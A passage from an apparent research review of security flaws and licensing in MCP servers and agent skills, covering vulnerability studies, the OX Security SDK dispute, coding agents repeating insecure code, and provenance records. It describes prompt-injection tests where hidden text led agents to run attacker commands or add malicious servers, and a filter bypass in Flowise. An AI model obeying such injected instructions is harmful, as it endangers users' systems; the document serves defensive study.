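Of the 438, 56.4% were real features of the code that the agent misjudged because it lacked context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database when the server already let its users change it. It also flagged flaws in stdio servers that only someone with direct access to the server could exploit, and that person would have easier ways to do damage. Trend Micro admits that some findings in this group might still be exploitable.

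The company excluded missing authentication from its count because most MCP servers have no authentication, so the 4.1% leaves out what may be the most common unsafe pattern. Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% allowed commands or code to be run remotely, and 19% allowed access to files outside the permitted folder.

Trend Micro then estimates that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories (4%) are exploitable, but it wrongly applies 4.1%, a share of findings, to the number of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 findings gives about 610 exploitable flaws, in at most 610 repositories (3.2%). The number of repositories is probably lower, since the 93 confirmed flaws were in only 68 repositories. But this estimate could also be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected, and the first agent may have missed some flaws.

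*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) confirmed a much higher share of the findings it tested. It analysed 10,121 MCP servers with SCAN-MCP, a program that uses a language model to trace how input could reach a dangerous operation. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of these, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and succeeded with 124 (82.7%).

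The gap between 4.1% and 82.7% comes partly from better filtering, but the two studies also used different criteria. Zha and colleagues confirmed a report if the predicted effect occurred in a sandbox, such as a command running or a file changing. Trend Micro also considered whether the effect gave an attacker anything that the server didn't already allow. A report about a tool that is supposed to run commands could easily be confirmed in the sandbox and still be of no concern to the tool's owner. Zha and colleagues say that their total describes the program's reports, not how common vulnerabilities are.

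Their study also found weaknesses that arise only when tools are combined. In their main example, one tool runs commands but blocks those on a list of dangerous ones, and another writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a blocked command to a file, then use the first to run the file. The researchers tested 20 reports of this type and confirmed 19. The final tool did not produce the effect by itself in any of the 19. Copying an otherwise safe file-writing tool into a server that already runs commands could therefore create a vulnerability.

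### Weaknesses in skills

The most careful count for skills is in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected all 48,682 skills in the ClawHub marketplace in March 2026 and looked for mistakes by honest authors, leaving out malicious skills. Their scanners flagged 3,428 cases in four main categories, and one researcher reviewed every case by hand.

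The scanners were right 95.0% of the time when they flagged an installation instruction that downloads a script and runs it immediately, but only 5.1% of the time when they flagged a skill for printing a password or key where the agent would read it. Only 22 of those flagged leaks were real, so a study that relied on the scanners would have reported about twenty times the real number.

The review confirmed 315 skills in which the agent's input could reach a command or be run as code. That is 0.6% of the marketplace, or 1.5% of the skills that contain any code. The true share is somewhat higher because the scan covered only Python and JavaScript. A second researcher independently labelled 150 of the cases, and agreement was lowest for this category, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.96 or more for the other three categories.

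Old dependencies were far more common. Among skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of these. The researchers also tried to exploit 22 flaws in the skills' own code and succeeded with 21. A marketplace that ranked skills by their number of dependency warnings would mostly be counting vulnerabilities that the agent's input can't reach, and would miss flaws in the skills' own code.

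The researchers also had a live agent use 200 of the flagged skills while reading text with hidden instructions. The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached the flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases where the command ran, the agent had put the hostile text into a command line, and its own shell ran part of that text before the skill started. Repairing the skill would not have helped there, because the unsafe pattern was in how the agent handled the text.

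### Four reasons why a pattern repeats

Tools can share a flaw because their developers made the same mistake independently, as happened with SQL injection long before MCP. The flaw may also come from copied code, a shared library, a common template or a language model, each of which leaves different traces.

A copied flaw is in the tool's own files, as in the forks of Anthropic's SQLite server. If the flaw is in a shared library instead, one new release of the library can fix it for everyone who installs the update.

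A flaw in a starter template is also copied into the files of each tool built from it. If the template leaves authentication off, it stays off in every server whose developer doesn't turn it on. Programs that generate servers can spread flaws in the same way. Trend Micro found one file with 14,764 blocks of defensive code, which it attributes to an automatic conversion of a web API into an MCP server. Any mistake in such a converter would appear in every server made with it, even if the developers had never seen each other's code.

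Tools can also share a flaw because they follow the same written standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has several official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. According to its security policy, many vulnerabilities arise when several SDKs implement the same part of the specification in the same unsafe way. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers therefore check whether the others have it too, so that they can release the fixes together.

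*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis of publicly disclosed flaws, includes one in a shared library, an official SDK whose HTTP code had no protection against DNS rebinding. The fix for this flaw, CVE-2025-66414, was to enable the protection in the SDK. Nobody seriously disputes that this was a flaw, but there is much less agreement about whether the way the SDKs start local servers is one too.

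### The dispute over the MCP SDKs

To start a local server, a client gives the SDK a command, such as one that runs a particular Python file. The SDK runs the command and tries to exchange messages with the new program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical vulnerability in every official SDK and said that any developer who builds on them inherits it. The danger arises when an outsider can choose the command, for example through a settings page where users add their own servers. OX ran commands on six live platforms and reported problems in many products. Its published table has ten entries, two with the same CVE number. Three of the entries are marked as patched.

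Anthropic declined to change the design. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that strongly criticises Anthropic, the company replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose software for building agents uses the same function, said that developers are responsible for checking input from untrusted sources. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that the maintainers want the protocol to be flexible enough for developers to run whatever they need.

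There is a good case for this position. The function exists to start programs, and it cannot distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. Equivalent functions in ordinary programming languages work the same way. Model Context Protocol's security policy also says that a malicious server can run any code once the user has started it, and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox.

OX's examples show that an application can use the function safely. In the one labelled as intended behaviour, the developer writes a fixed command into the program, and an outsider cannot change it. All ten entries in the table are for products built with the SDKs, not for an SDK itself. The headline figure of more than 150 million downloads is therefore a poor measure of exposure, since it includes downloads by developers who used a fixed command.

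The safeguards an application puts around the function also matter. The stated design of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, requires the user to approve changes to the list of MCP servers. OX found that in Windsurf, a similar editor, hidden instructions could make the agent add a server whose command then ran without any action by the user.

The argument for changing the SDKs is that developers often get this wrong. The function gives them no warning, and even those who know about the danger may fail to prevent it. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input, but OX bypassed these checks in one step by using an option of a permitted program. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts that developers should be responsible for what they build, but argues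 that OX's many successful attacks show they are failing in that responsibility.

OX proposed several changes. Blocking high-risk programs by default would give weak protection because a permitted program can often be made to run something else, as the Flowise case shows. Letting users choose only from complete commands written by the developer would stop the attack, but it would also stop them from adding servers of their choice, which is a main reason for using MCP in a coding agent.

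The most modest proposal is a setting that developers must switch on before the SDK will accept commands from outside, with a name that makes the danger obvious. It would not protect anyone whose developer switches it on without adding checks, but it would take little work to add, and developers would see the warning at the moment they make the mistake. Anthropic instead chose a note in the documentation, which is easier to miss. After OX's first report, it added advice to use stdio adapters "with caution". The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification still includes stdio.

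The function works as its designers intended, but it also makes a serious mistake easy. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends partly on the definition. Either way, the affected products share the problem because they use the same library, and the dispute is no evidence that their developers copied code from one another.

### Code written by AI

Coding agents can repeat unsafe patterns from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

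In one part, the agents had to write a new web application in a folder that already held other applications. The 96 tasks were made from 24 applications in four programming frameworks. The neighbouring applications weren't needed for the task, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each. They tested whether the new application worked and attacked it to check its security. On average, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none.

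The effect was much larger in the other part, which used five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either did or didn't check that data would fit in the memory set aside for it. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code lacked the check. The gap appeared in every model tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

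The agents seem to have followed specific examples, not just a general impression of sloppy work. The new application's security barely changed when the neighbouring applications had flaws of a kind that could not occur in it. Agents with secure neighbouring applications also did better than agents with none.

Agents repeated more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when told to be careful about security, but the security instruction didn't remove the effect. When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the effect. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate, so the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code is better evidence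 than these answers.

None of the tasks involved MCP servers or skills, and the C and C++ tasks were deliberately set at places where programmers had already made mistakes, so the 35.4 points are not an estimate for everyday work on agent tools. But the mechanism would also apply if a developer asked an agent to add a tool to a server that already has unsafe tools, or gave the agent someone else's server as an example. The new code could then have the same flaw while sharing little text with the old code, and the clone-detection methods would probably miss it.

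Trend Micro offers weak evidence that AI-written code is associated with flaws in MCP servers. Of the 68 repositories with confirmed vulnerabilities, 42.6% showed signs of AI-generated code, compared with an estimate of at least 20% for all the repositories. But Trend Micro doesn't say which signs it counted for the 42.6%, and the comparison depends on them. Two of the signs are emojis in source code, found in 19.3% of all the repositories, and unused imports, found in 50.3%. If unused imports were enough to count, the vulnerable repositories would look less AI-written than the rest.

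Contributor records suggest the opposite. They show AI bot activity in only 3% of the vulnerable repositories (two of 68), compared with 8.3% overall. This evidence is inconclusive too, because the count is so small and the records miss developers who paste in AI-written code under their own names. Large projects may also be more likely both to contain a flaw and to show some sign of AI, because they have more code.

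### Prevalence and copying

Kumar and colleagues mention that people routinely clone and deploy open-source MCP servers, but a rate of 86.0% of servers with at least one weakness does not show that copying has spread the weaknesses. At that rate, two servers picked at random will both have a weakness about 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86), even if their developers have never seen each other's code.

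Li and colleagues' lower figure is no easier to interpret, because they counted every skill in the marketplace separately and did not merge near-identical ones. Their 315 vulnerable skills could be separate mistakes or a much smaller number of mistakes that people copied many times. They also found that in 78.3% of the skills with vulnerable dependencies, the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The author may have copied an old manifest, started from an old template, or accepted an old version number from a language model, all of which would leave the same line in the file.

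Researchers would need to trace the flawed lines through the tools' version histories to show that copying spread a pattern. If they can't, they could look for tools that share both the flawed lines and odd details, such as a misspelt variable name, that a shared library or template would not explain.

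## Who wrote a copied tool, and under what licence

Version history can show who wrote the code as well as where a flaw came from. A copier also needs to know who wrote it for legal reasons, because copyright normally belongs to the author or the author's employer, and other people need permission to copy, change or republish the work. A licence is a standing offer of that permission to anyone who meets its conditions.

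Putting code on a public website doesn't give people permission to reuse it. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) explains that if a project has no licence, copyright law reserves all rights to the author. An author who wants to give up those rights has to say so, usually by dedicating the code to the public domain. Even that may not fully work, because some countries don't let authors waive their copyright completely.

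### What a licence requires of a copier

Most open-source licences allow people to use, change and republish the code, including commercially. They differ mainly in what they ask for in return.

| Type | Examples | What someone who republishes the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD | Keep the licence text and the copyright notice |
| Copyleft | GPL | Also release any work based on the code under the same licence, with its source code |
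| Weak copyleft | LGPL, Mozilla | Keep the original code and any changes to it under the same licence, though the program around it can have another |

Creative Commons licences, which people use more for text and images than for software, range from requiring only credit to requiring the same licence for anything based on the work.

Attribution is therefore a legal duty, even under the most permissive common licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which Jahanshahi and colleagues describe, the creator of a model-railway program sued a man who had put its code into commercial software without following its licence. The court held that breaking the terms of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. The developers of BusyBox, a set of small Linux programs, sued several companies that had distributed it without the source code or the text of the GPL. Those cases often ended with the company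 agreeing to release the code.

These duties mostly apply when someone passes the code on. A person who installs a GPL skill for her own use doesn't have to publish anything. But if she later publishes a project that contains the skill, she is distributing the skill and has to follow the licence terms.

### What happens when one folder leaves a repository

Suppose a public repository contains thirty skills and one MIT licence file in its top-level folder. A developer copies a single skill's folder into another project, without the licence file. The original author still offers the skill under the MIT licence, which requires copies to include its text and the copyright notice. If the developer republishes the folder without them, he has not met that condition, and the next person to find the copy will see no licence.

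This copy looks exactly like a skill whose author never chose a licence. The developer can fix the copy by adding the missing licence file, but if the author never chose a licence, only the copyright holder can grant one.

| Problem | How it arises | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| No licence found | The original repository had none either | Permission from the copyright holder |
| Licence text lost in copying | The text was at the top of the repository, outside the skill's folder | The text and notice from the original |
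| Conflicting licences | The developer put the folder into a project whose licence is incompatible with the skill's | A change of licence, separate permission, or removal |
| Label with no text behind it | SKILL.md names a licence, but the folder doesn't contain its text | The missing text, or confirmation from the copyright holder |

"No licence found" is a search result and may be wrong, because the search may have missed terms in a README (a project's introductory page), a comment at the top of a script, or the details of a published package.

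Conflicts can be hard to see because a repository's main licence appears to cover everything inside it. If someone copies a GPL skill into a project with an MIT file at the top, most readers will assume the skill is under the MIT licence too. Some source files also had a different licence after copying, according to an earlier study cited by Jahanshahi and colleagues, and in some cases the person who reused the file had changed the licence.

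A skill's licence field is inside SKILL.md, so it stays with that file even if the full licence text is lost. This is a good reason for authors to fill it in. But a line such as "MIT" contains neither the terms nor the name of the person to credit. There is no separate author field, so anyone who wants credit has to put a name in the general metadata, as zebbern did in `idor-testing`.

### Why 11.25% is not the share of licensed skills

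Few authors use the licence field, and a skill works equally well without a licence. Jia and colleagues found the field in 11.25% of the 1,434,046 skills in their snapshot of SkillsMP, or about 161,000. By comparison, 99.5% had a name and 20.12% had a version number.

The other 88.75% may still be licensed, because the study counted fields in SKILL.md, and a licence file at the top of a repository can cover every skill the owner wrote. Nobody appears to have counted how many skills are covered this way. An earlier study of GitHub in general found that 34% of repositories had no licence file, but repositories with skills may be quite different.

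A licence at the top of a repository is weaker evidence that a skill is licensed if the skill was copied. People can only license work that they own or have permission to license, so copying hundreds of skills into a catalogue and adding an MIT file doesn't put other people's work under the MIT licence. Much of the copying on GitHub comes from catalogues like these, so counting every skill in a licensed repository as licensed would overstate the number that are.

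The 11.25% also isn't a minimum for the share of skills that people are free to reuse, because a licence field can contain terms that forbid reuse. The licence field in Anthropic's `docx` skill, for example, begins with "Proprietary".

MCP servers probably do somewhat better, because developers often publish them as packages and package collections have a standard place for the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found incomplete licence information in 7.3% of npm packages and 13.43% of PyPI packages. That research covered packages of all kinds and could not show whether a declared licence was right for code copied from elsewhere.

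### Licence risks in copied open-source code

The largest study of licences and copying covers ordinary open-source software. Jahanshahi and colleagues used the World of Code archive to find pairs of projects that contained identical files. They treated the project with the earliest version as the source and left out pairs with the same owner. They looked up each project's licences and rated the combination as no issue, low risk or high risk.

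They found about 212 million pairs that shared at least ten files. Of these, 39% were high risk and 48% had no issue. Among all pairs that shared at least one file, 55% were high risk. These figures assume the least risky combination of licences when a project had several. Assuming the riskiest combination instead raises the 39% to 51%.

The researchers call this potential noncompliance, which is not the same as infringement. They did not test what someone would have to show to establish infringement: that copyright protects the copied material, that the copier had no permission, and that no legal exception applies, such as fair use in the United States.

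Much of the 39% also comes from pairs in which the researchers detected no licence for either project (35 million of the 82 million high-risk pairs). They searched for files with "license" in the path, so a project that states its terms only in a README or a source file would count as having no licence. They also used each project's latest licence instead of the one it had when the code was copied.

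Their ratings compare only broad types of licence, so they overstate some risks and understate others. Copying from one Creative Commons project to another is always rated high risk, even if both use the same licence. Copying between two copyleft projects is always rated as no issue, although version 2 of the GPL can conflict with version 3.

The study's most important gap for agent tools is attribution, because it didn't check whether copiers kept the original licence notice. It rates a pair "no issue" when permissively licensed code moves into a project that has any licence of its own, but the copier still has to keep that notice. Notices are easily lost when a folder or file is copied, so some of the 48% probably have this problem. The share of pairs that breach a licence could therefore be lower or higher than 39%.

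Developers seem to pay little attention to licences when they choose what to copy. The researchers modelled which projects had supplied files to others, using a sample of 572,173 projects, 46% of which had no detected licence. After allowing for factors such as size, age, activity and popularity, licence type and its interaction with programming language accounted for less than 2% of the variation that the model explained.

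A licence checker that reads only manifests would miss nearly all of these risks. The researchers checked 57,341 high-risk pairs of projects with at least ten shared files to see whether one project had ever imported a package that the other provided. They found such a link in 1,396 pairs, or 2.43%. Their abstract describes this as a share of all the reuse they detected, but they sampled only high-risk pairs. The true share is probably a little higher, because the search covered eleven programming languages and left out some major ones, including C, C++, PHP and Ruby.

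### From possible conflicts to confirmed ones

Reading the copied files rules out most apparent licence conflicts. He et al. compared the licences of projects that shared files and had at least ten stars, and found 41,777 possible conflicts in 3,687 pairs of projects. They then checked the 326 in which the receiving project had more than 1,000 stars.

The first review found 60 likely violations among the 326 cases. The second checked the licence of each copied file rather than the licence of the whole project, and confirmed 39. The two reviews agreed on 93.6% of cases. In all 21 disagreements, the second review cleared what the first had judged a likely violation, as one would expect when the reviewer has more specific information.

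The confirmed share is therefore 39 out of 326, or 12.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 16%. The denominator is 326 because nobody checked the rest of the 41,777. Applying 12.0% to the full set would give about 5,000 conflicts, but this is only a guess, because popular projects may take more care over licences than small ones, or may copy different things.

In 98 of the false alarms, both projects had included the same third-party library, so neither had copied from the other. In 43, the code had been copied in the opposite direction from the one assumed, and in 35, both projects had the same author or owner, who can offer the same work on different terms. Others involved generated code or projects that offered a choice of licences. Most of these mistakes could also affect the 39% figure from Jahanshahi and colleagues, who compared the licences of whole projects too.

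In one of the confirmed cases, He and colleagues found source code under version 3 of the GPL in CodeLite, a program for writing code, whose own codebase is under version 2. Both are copyleft licences, so a comparison by type would have missed the conflict. If a project offers its code under version 2 "or any later version", people can avoid the conflict by choosing version 3.

Licence conflicts and known security flaws tend to occur in different kinds of copies. Vendored libraries account for most of the copies with known vulnerabilities but only 22% of the possible licence conflicts. Just over half of the possible conflicts are in forks and other copies that developers kept in sync with a source. A search focused on vendored libraries would therefore miss most of the possible licence conflicts.

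### Permissive labels on AI models and datasets

Jewitt and colleagues studied the fourth problem, a licence label without the licence text. They looked at models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and at GitHub applications that use those models. Everything in this part of the study had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. They searched the files with ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, and counted a text as present if at least 90% of it was there.

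| Artefact | Number with a permissive label | Had the licence text | Had the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The table makes the difference between the two sites look larger than it is. Uploaders fill in the licence labels on Hugging Face, but the researchers worked out the applications' labels from their files. An application with no licence file would rarely have received a label, and so would rarely be in the table. The difference is still big in the full collection, before this selection, where 39.8% of applications had no licence file, compared with 96.5% of datasets and 93.4% of models.

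The researchers think the design of the two sites explains this. GitHub users expect a licence file at the top of a repository, while Hugging Face displays the licence as a label on the artefact's page. The licence field in SKILL.md is a similar label, but skills are mostly on GitHub. It is hard to say whether skill authors more often add a licence file or fill in the field, and the audit did not include skills.

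Jewitt and colleagues call the practice "permissive washing". The name suggests an intention to mislead, which they did not measure and which seems unlikely in most cases. Someone who selects "MIT" from a menu probably wants other people to use their work, and a court might well treat the label as permission. But if the work comes without a licence text or a notice, a careful copier has neither to pass on. The researchers describe the legal position as ambiguous and say they can't give legal advice.

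The second part of the audit checked whether people who build on an artefact keep its notices. It started with the few models and datasets that had both a licence text and a notice. Only 16 of 58 models (27.6%) kept the notice from a dataset they were trained on, and applications kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

These figures don't show how often developers break their attribution obligations, although the paper says they do so routinely. The researchers identified the applications by finding Python code that loads a model by name. Many such programs download the model from Hugging Face when they run and never contain a copy, so their developers may have no duty to include its notice. Whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data is also disputed. The legal position of a copied skill is much simpler, because the new repository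 contains the author's own text. If copyright protects that text and the licence requires a notice, the copier has to keep the notice.

Catalogues can mislabel a skill's licence. A catalogue page titled *Anthropic Skills (foundational)* gives "MIT" as the licence for eight skills from Anthropic's public repository, including `xlsx`. But according to the repository's README, many of its skills are under Apache 2.0 and four, including `xlsx`, are not open source. The label is probably an honest mistake, but anyone who relied on it would think they could republish a skill that Anthropic has not released under MIT. A listing doesn't itself give permission to reuse a skill. Under the terms of the marketplace agentskill.sh, for instance, each skill stays under its owner's licence.

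### Anthropic's `docx` skill and its public copy

The `docx` skill for Word documents is labelled "Proprietary. LICENSE.txt has complete terms" in the SKILL.md text in *Docx*, a listing on the marketplace MCPServers.org. Anthropic's README describes the skill as "source-available, not open source", so people can read it but don't have the freedoms of an open-source licence. According to the README, Anthropic shared the four document skills as a reference for developers.

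In *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2026) describes the licence as restrictive and says it prohibits extraction, derivatives and distribution. According to *anthropics/skills (Anthropic official skills)*, a page by moltchat-agent-commons, the repository has no top-level licence. Each folder has its own licence file, and those for the document skills refer to the user's agreement with Anthropic. Moltchat-agent-commons gives these terms as its reason for linking to the skills instead of reproducing them.

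Zhu and colleagues matched the public copy by the GitHub user davila7 to Anthropic's original, but they didn't compare the licence files. The copy apparently changed before or after they measured it, because a *docx* listing on the marketplace Playbooks gives the file's size as 9.9 KB, about half the length they measured. It still has the "Proprietary" label.

Copying preserved the licence label better than the record of who wrote the skill. skills.sh's *docx* listing for the same copy says it originally came from Anthropic's repository, while Playbooks says it is most likely a fork of OpenClaw's `docx` skill. Whom a person would ask for permission therefore depends on which marketplace they looked at.

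None of this shows that davila7 did anything wrong. Anthropic may have given permission, and the user's agreement with Anthropic may allow more than the short descriptions of the licence suggest. Anthropic clearly expects some copying, since its README has instructions for installing the document skills in Claude Code, which places the files on users' machines. Anthropic also encourages people to browse the repository for inspiration. Copyright generally protects a text's wording, not the method it describes, so a developer could learn from the skill and write a new one in their own words.

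Under GitHub's terms of service, anyone who makes a repository public allows other users to view it and fork it on GitHub, whatever its licence says. Davila7's copy, which Zhu and colleagues call a fork, is a folder in a differently named repository, `claude-code-templates`, and it is less clear whether the permission extends to that. The permission doesn't cover copies outside GitHub. Each of the 515 installs of this copy that skills.sh counted put the files on somebody's computer, and that person would need permission from another source, such as their own agreement with Anthropic.

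A company can avoid this uncertainty by using a standard licence. Sigma, which sells data-analysis software, publishes its skills under Apache 2.0 and states that its customer agreement doesn't govern them. Anyone can therefore copy a Sigma skill under the Apache terms, whether or not they are a customer.

### Whether skills need licences

On 6 April 2026, Duan asked the Open Source Initiative's mailing list whether skills need licences at all. The Initiative approves open-source licences, but people on the list give their own opinions. Duan doubted whether copyright could protect instructions for an AI system, because he understood the US Copyright Office to have said that prompts don't qualify.

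Fontana (2026) replied in *Licensing AI Agent Skills* that this was a misreading. The Copyright Office was discussing what an AI system produces. Writing a prompt does not, by itself, give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Fontana read an earlier report by the Office to mean that a sufficiently creative prompt may itself be protected. He thought that skills generally do need licences and that copyright probably protects at least some of them.

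Fontana's distinction helps with skills that people write, since detailed instructions can be as creative as any other technical writing. It is less reassuring for skills that an AI system writes, because those skills are themselves outputs. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills they maintain. They usually start with a language model's draft, then review the text by hand and test the workflow where they can. On the Copyright Office's view, asking for the draft would not make them its authors, though their own additions and revisions could still be protected. Someone who copies the finished file can't tell which sentences a person wrote.

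If copyright doesn't protect a skill, nobody needs a licence to copy it, and the author can't use copyright law to demand credit. A contract could still restrict people who have agreed to it. This may matter for the `docx` skill, because its terms refer to the user's agreement with Anthropic. But those terms normally wouldn't bind someone who found a copy elsewhere and had no agreement with Anthropic.

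People also disagree about which kind of licence to use. *Scripted Knowledge*, a legal commentary on Anthropic's skills, argues that Creative Commons licences suit the skills' text better than software licences do, and that the scripts are probably not original enough for copyright. The claim about scripts seems too broad for skills in general. A five-line script that calls a library may have only one sensible form, but some skills contain long programs whose authors made many choices. A Creative Commons licence for the text would also leave users unsure which licence, if any, covers the scripts in the same folder.

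Fontana considers ordinary open-source licences completely appropriate for skills that copyright protects, and notes that projects already use them for much non-software material. One licence can then cover the whole folder. He added that he was coming round to using them even where copyright protection is relatively doubtful, which he had long resisted. In the list's archive of his exchange with Duan, the lawyer Pamela Chestek asks him to elaborate.

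A practical argument for Fontana's newer view is that a permissive licence spares users from having to decide whether copyright protects a skill. If it does, the licence gives them permission, and if it doesn't, they need none. The main drawback is that people may follow conditions that have no legal force, though including a licence text and a name takes little effort. Under a restrictive licence, anyone who wants to do something it forbids still has to find out whether copyright protects the skill, and no one in the debate cites a court ruling on skills.

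The answer may also depend on the country. In *AI-MIT License 1.0*, a March 2026 discussion of a proposed licence for AI-generated code, Katz (2026) warned that the list leans towards US copyright law and that the scope of copyright varies between countries. Two people in different countries could therefore open the same public repository, and only one of them might need a licence to copy a skill from it.

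## Recording and reconstructing where a tool came from

Someone with a copied tool has to find out where it came from before asking its author for permission or looking for a security fix. This takes a minute if the person who copied it recorded the source. Without a record, anyone tracing the tool has to infer its source from the files and their history, which is slower and much less certain.

### What a provenance record contains

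A useful record has six items.

| Item | Typical form | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address of the repository and folder | Where would a fix appear? |
| Exact version | A commit, or a release that nobody can alter | Did the source have a known flaw at the time? |
| Content hash | A hash of the copied folder | Has anyone changed the files since? |
| Changes | A list of local edits | Did the copier add or remove a flaw, and what would an update overwrite? |
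| Author | The name in the original | Who should get credit, and who can grant permission? |
| Licence | The full text and copyright notice | On what terms may people reuse the tool? |

A tool may be copied from a source other than its author. Suppose Ana writes a skill, a catalogue copies it, and Ben installs it from the catalogue. To judge whether his copy has a flaw, Ben needs to know which version the catalogue had. But if he needs a licence, he has to ask Ana, and he can't learn that she is the author from a record that names only the catalogue.

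A commit identifies the copied version more reliably than a version number does. Developers type version numbers such as 1.0 by hand and may forget to change them after an edit. Git, the program that tracks changes in GitHub repositories, computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so two different versions practically never have the same one. He et al. recommend a program that runs whenever a developer commits copied files and saves the source's address, the source's commit and the local changes.

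Some skills also need a review date. Duncan Brown, who carefully documented his fork of the scientific-writing skill, also wrote one that prepares research budgets for Syracuse University. It relies on salary caps and overhead rates that change, so an old copy will keep producing budgets with outdated figures. For skills like this, GW OSPO recommends naming a maintainer and setting a review schedule at publication.

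### How often people record a source

In ordinary open-source software, He and colleagues found a recorded source for 4.25% of copy events and a recorded version for 1.97%. Their program searched commit messages, linked discussions and part of each copied file, and counted only details that identify a specific source, such as a web address, a commit identifier or a statement that the file came from a named project.

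The researchers checked 100 events by hand. Of the 50 that the program had marked as having a source, 45 did. Of the 50 it had marked as having none, six did have one. Those six matter because nearly all copy events were marked as having none. If those 50 are typical of all events marked that way, the true share with a recorded source is about 15%, though with such a small sample it could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 27%. He et al. describe 4.25% as a lower bound but don't make this calculation. Even at 27%, nearly three-quarters of copies would have no recorded source.

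The share also varies a lot between kinds of copy.

| Kind of copy | Source recorded | Version recorded | Median age of files when copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware drivers | 21.9% | 20.5% | 155 days |
| Vendored libraries | 10.5% | 2.3% | 107 days |
| Forks and copies kept in step with a source | 10.3% | 8.9% | 7 days |
| Templates and starter code | 6.2% | 0.3% | 229 days |
| Configuration files | 3.7% | 1.3% | 91 days |
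| Single functions and algorithms | 2.2% | 1.1% | 141 days |

Hardware driver developers do best at recording where copied code came from, largely because Linux kernel maintainers often move fixes between versions and their workflow calls for a line naming the original commit. Without such a custom, developers rarely record the source. Only about 200 copy events, or 0.03% of the total, had a commit message in which the developer simply wrote that a file came from a named source.

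Many MCP servers start from a template. For templates in general, only about one copy in 300 had a recorded version. No one has made a similar count for agent tools.

Skills often lack the details needed to tell them apart. Only about a fifth of the skills in the snapshot by Jia and colleagues had a version field, and more than half shared a name with another skill. Most of the shared names appeared in more than one repository. About a quarter of the skills shared a description with another, and 11.57% had a front-matter name that differed from their folder name. A note that a project uses version 1.0 of `code-review` could therefore refer to any of several skills.

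Jia and colleagues recommend that developers record the source repository and a fixed version whenever they reuse a skill. Their snapshot dates from early June 2026, less than two months after GitHub introduced `gh skill`, so it probably contains few of the records this command writes.

### What installers record

Several mechanisms can supply parts of a provenance record, and people sometimes treat them as interchangeable. Each one proves something different.

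| Mechanism | What it can prove or show | What it leaves open | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer record | Where the installer got the files | Whether that source was itself a copy | Vercel's installer and `gh skill` |
| Versioned reference | Which version to fetch | Whether that version is safe | `gh skill`, Claude Code plugins and the MCP Registry |
| Registry identity check | Which account or domain published an entry | Who wrote the code | The MCP Registry |
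| Signed build attestation | Which source code a package came from | Whether that code is safe | Not required by the MCP Registry |
| Software bill of materials | Which components a tool uses | Which tool it was copied from | Mostly research on skills |

For skills in a user's personal folder, Vercel's installer, the Skills CLI, saves the source repository, the path within it, a hash of the folder, and the times of installation and update. For skills inside a project, the format that agentskills-cli documents includes a SHA-256 hash of the installed folder, so a program can detect whether anyone has changed the files. But the example entry identifies the source only by repository and path, without a commit or release. To find out which version is installed, somebody would have to hash older versions in the same way until one matched.

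The `gh skill` command saves the repository, the version and git's own hash of the source folder, which anyone with the repository's history can look up. If the user doesn't choose a version, the command takes the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the newest version on the main branch, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*.

The record that GitHub puts in SKILL.md stays with the skill, but it describes the source folder. If the user edits the copy, the record does not change, so it still shows where the copy came from but no longer describes its contents. Because the record is ordinary text, anyone can delete it or paste a trusted skill's record into a malicious one.

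Writing the record into SKILL.md also changes the file's hash, so a search for exact duplicates would not match the installed skill to its source unless it ignored the added lines.

### Versioned references

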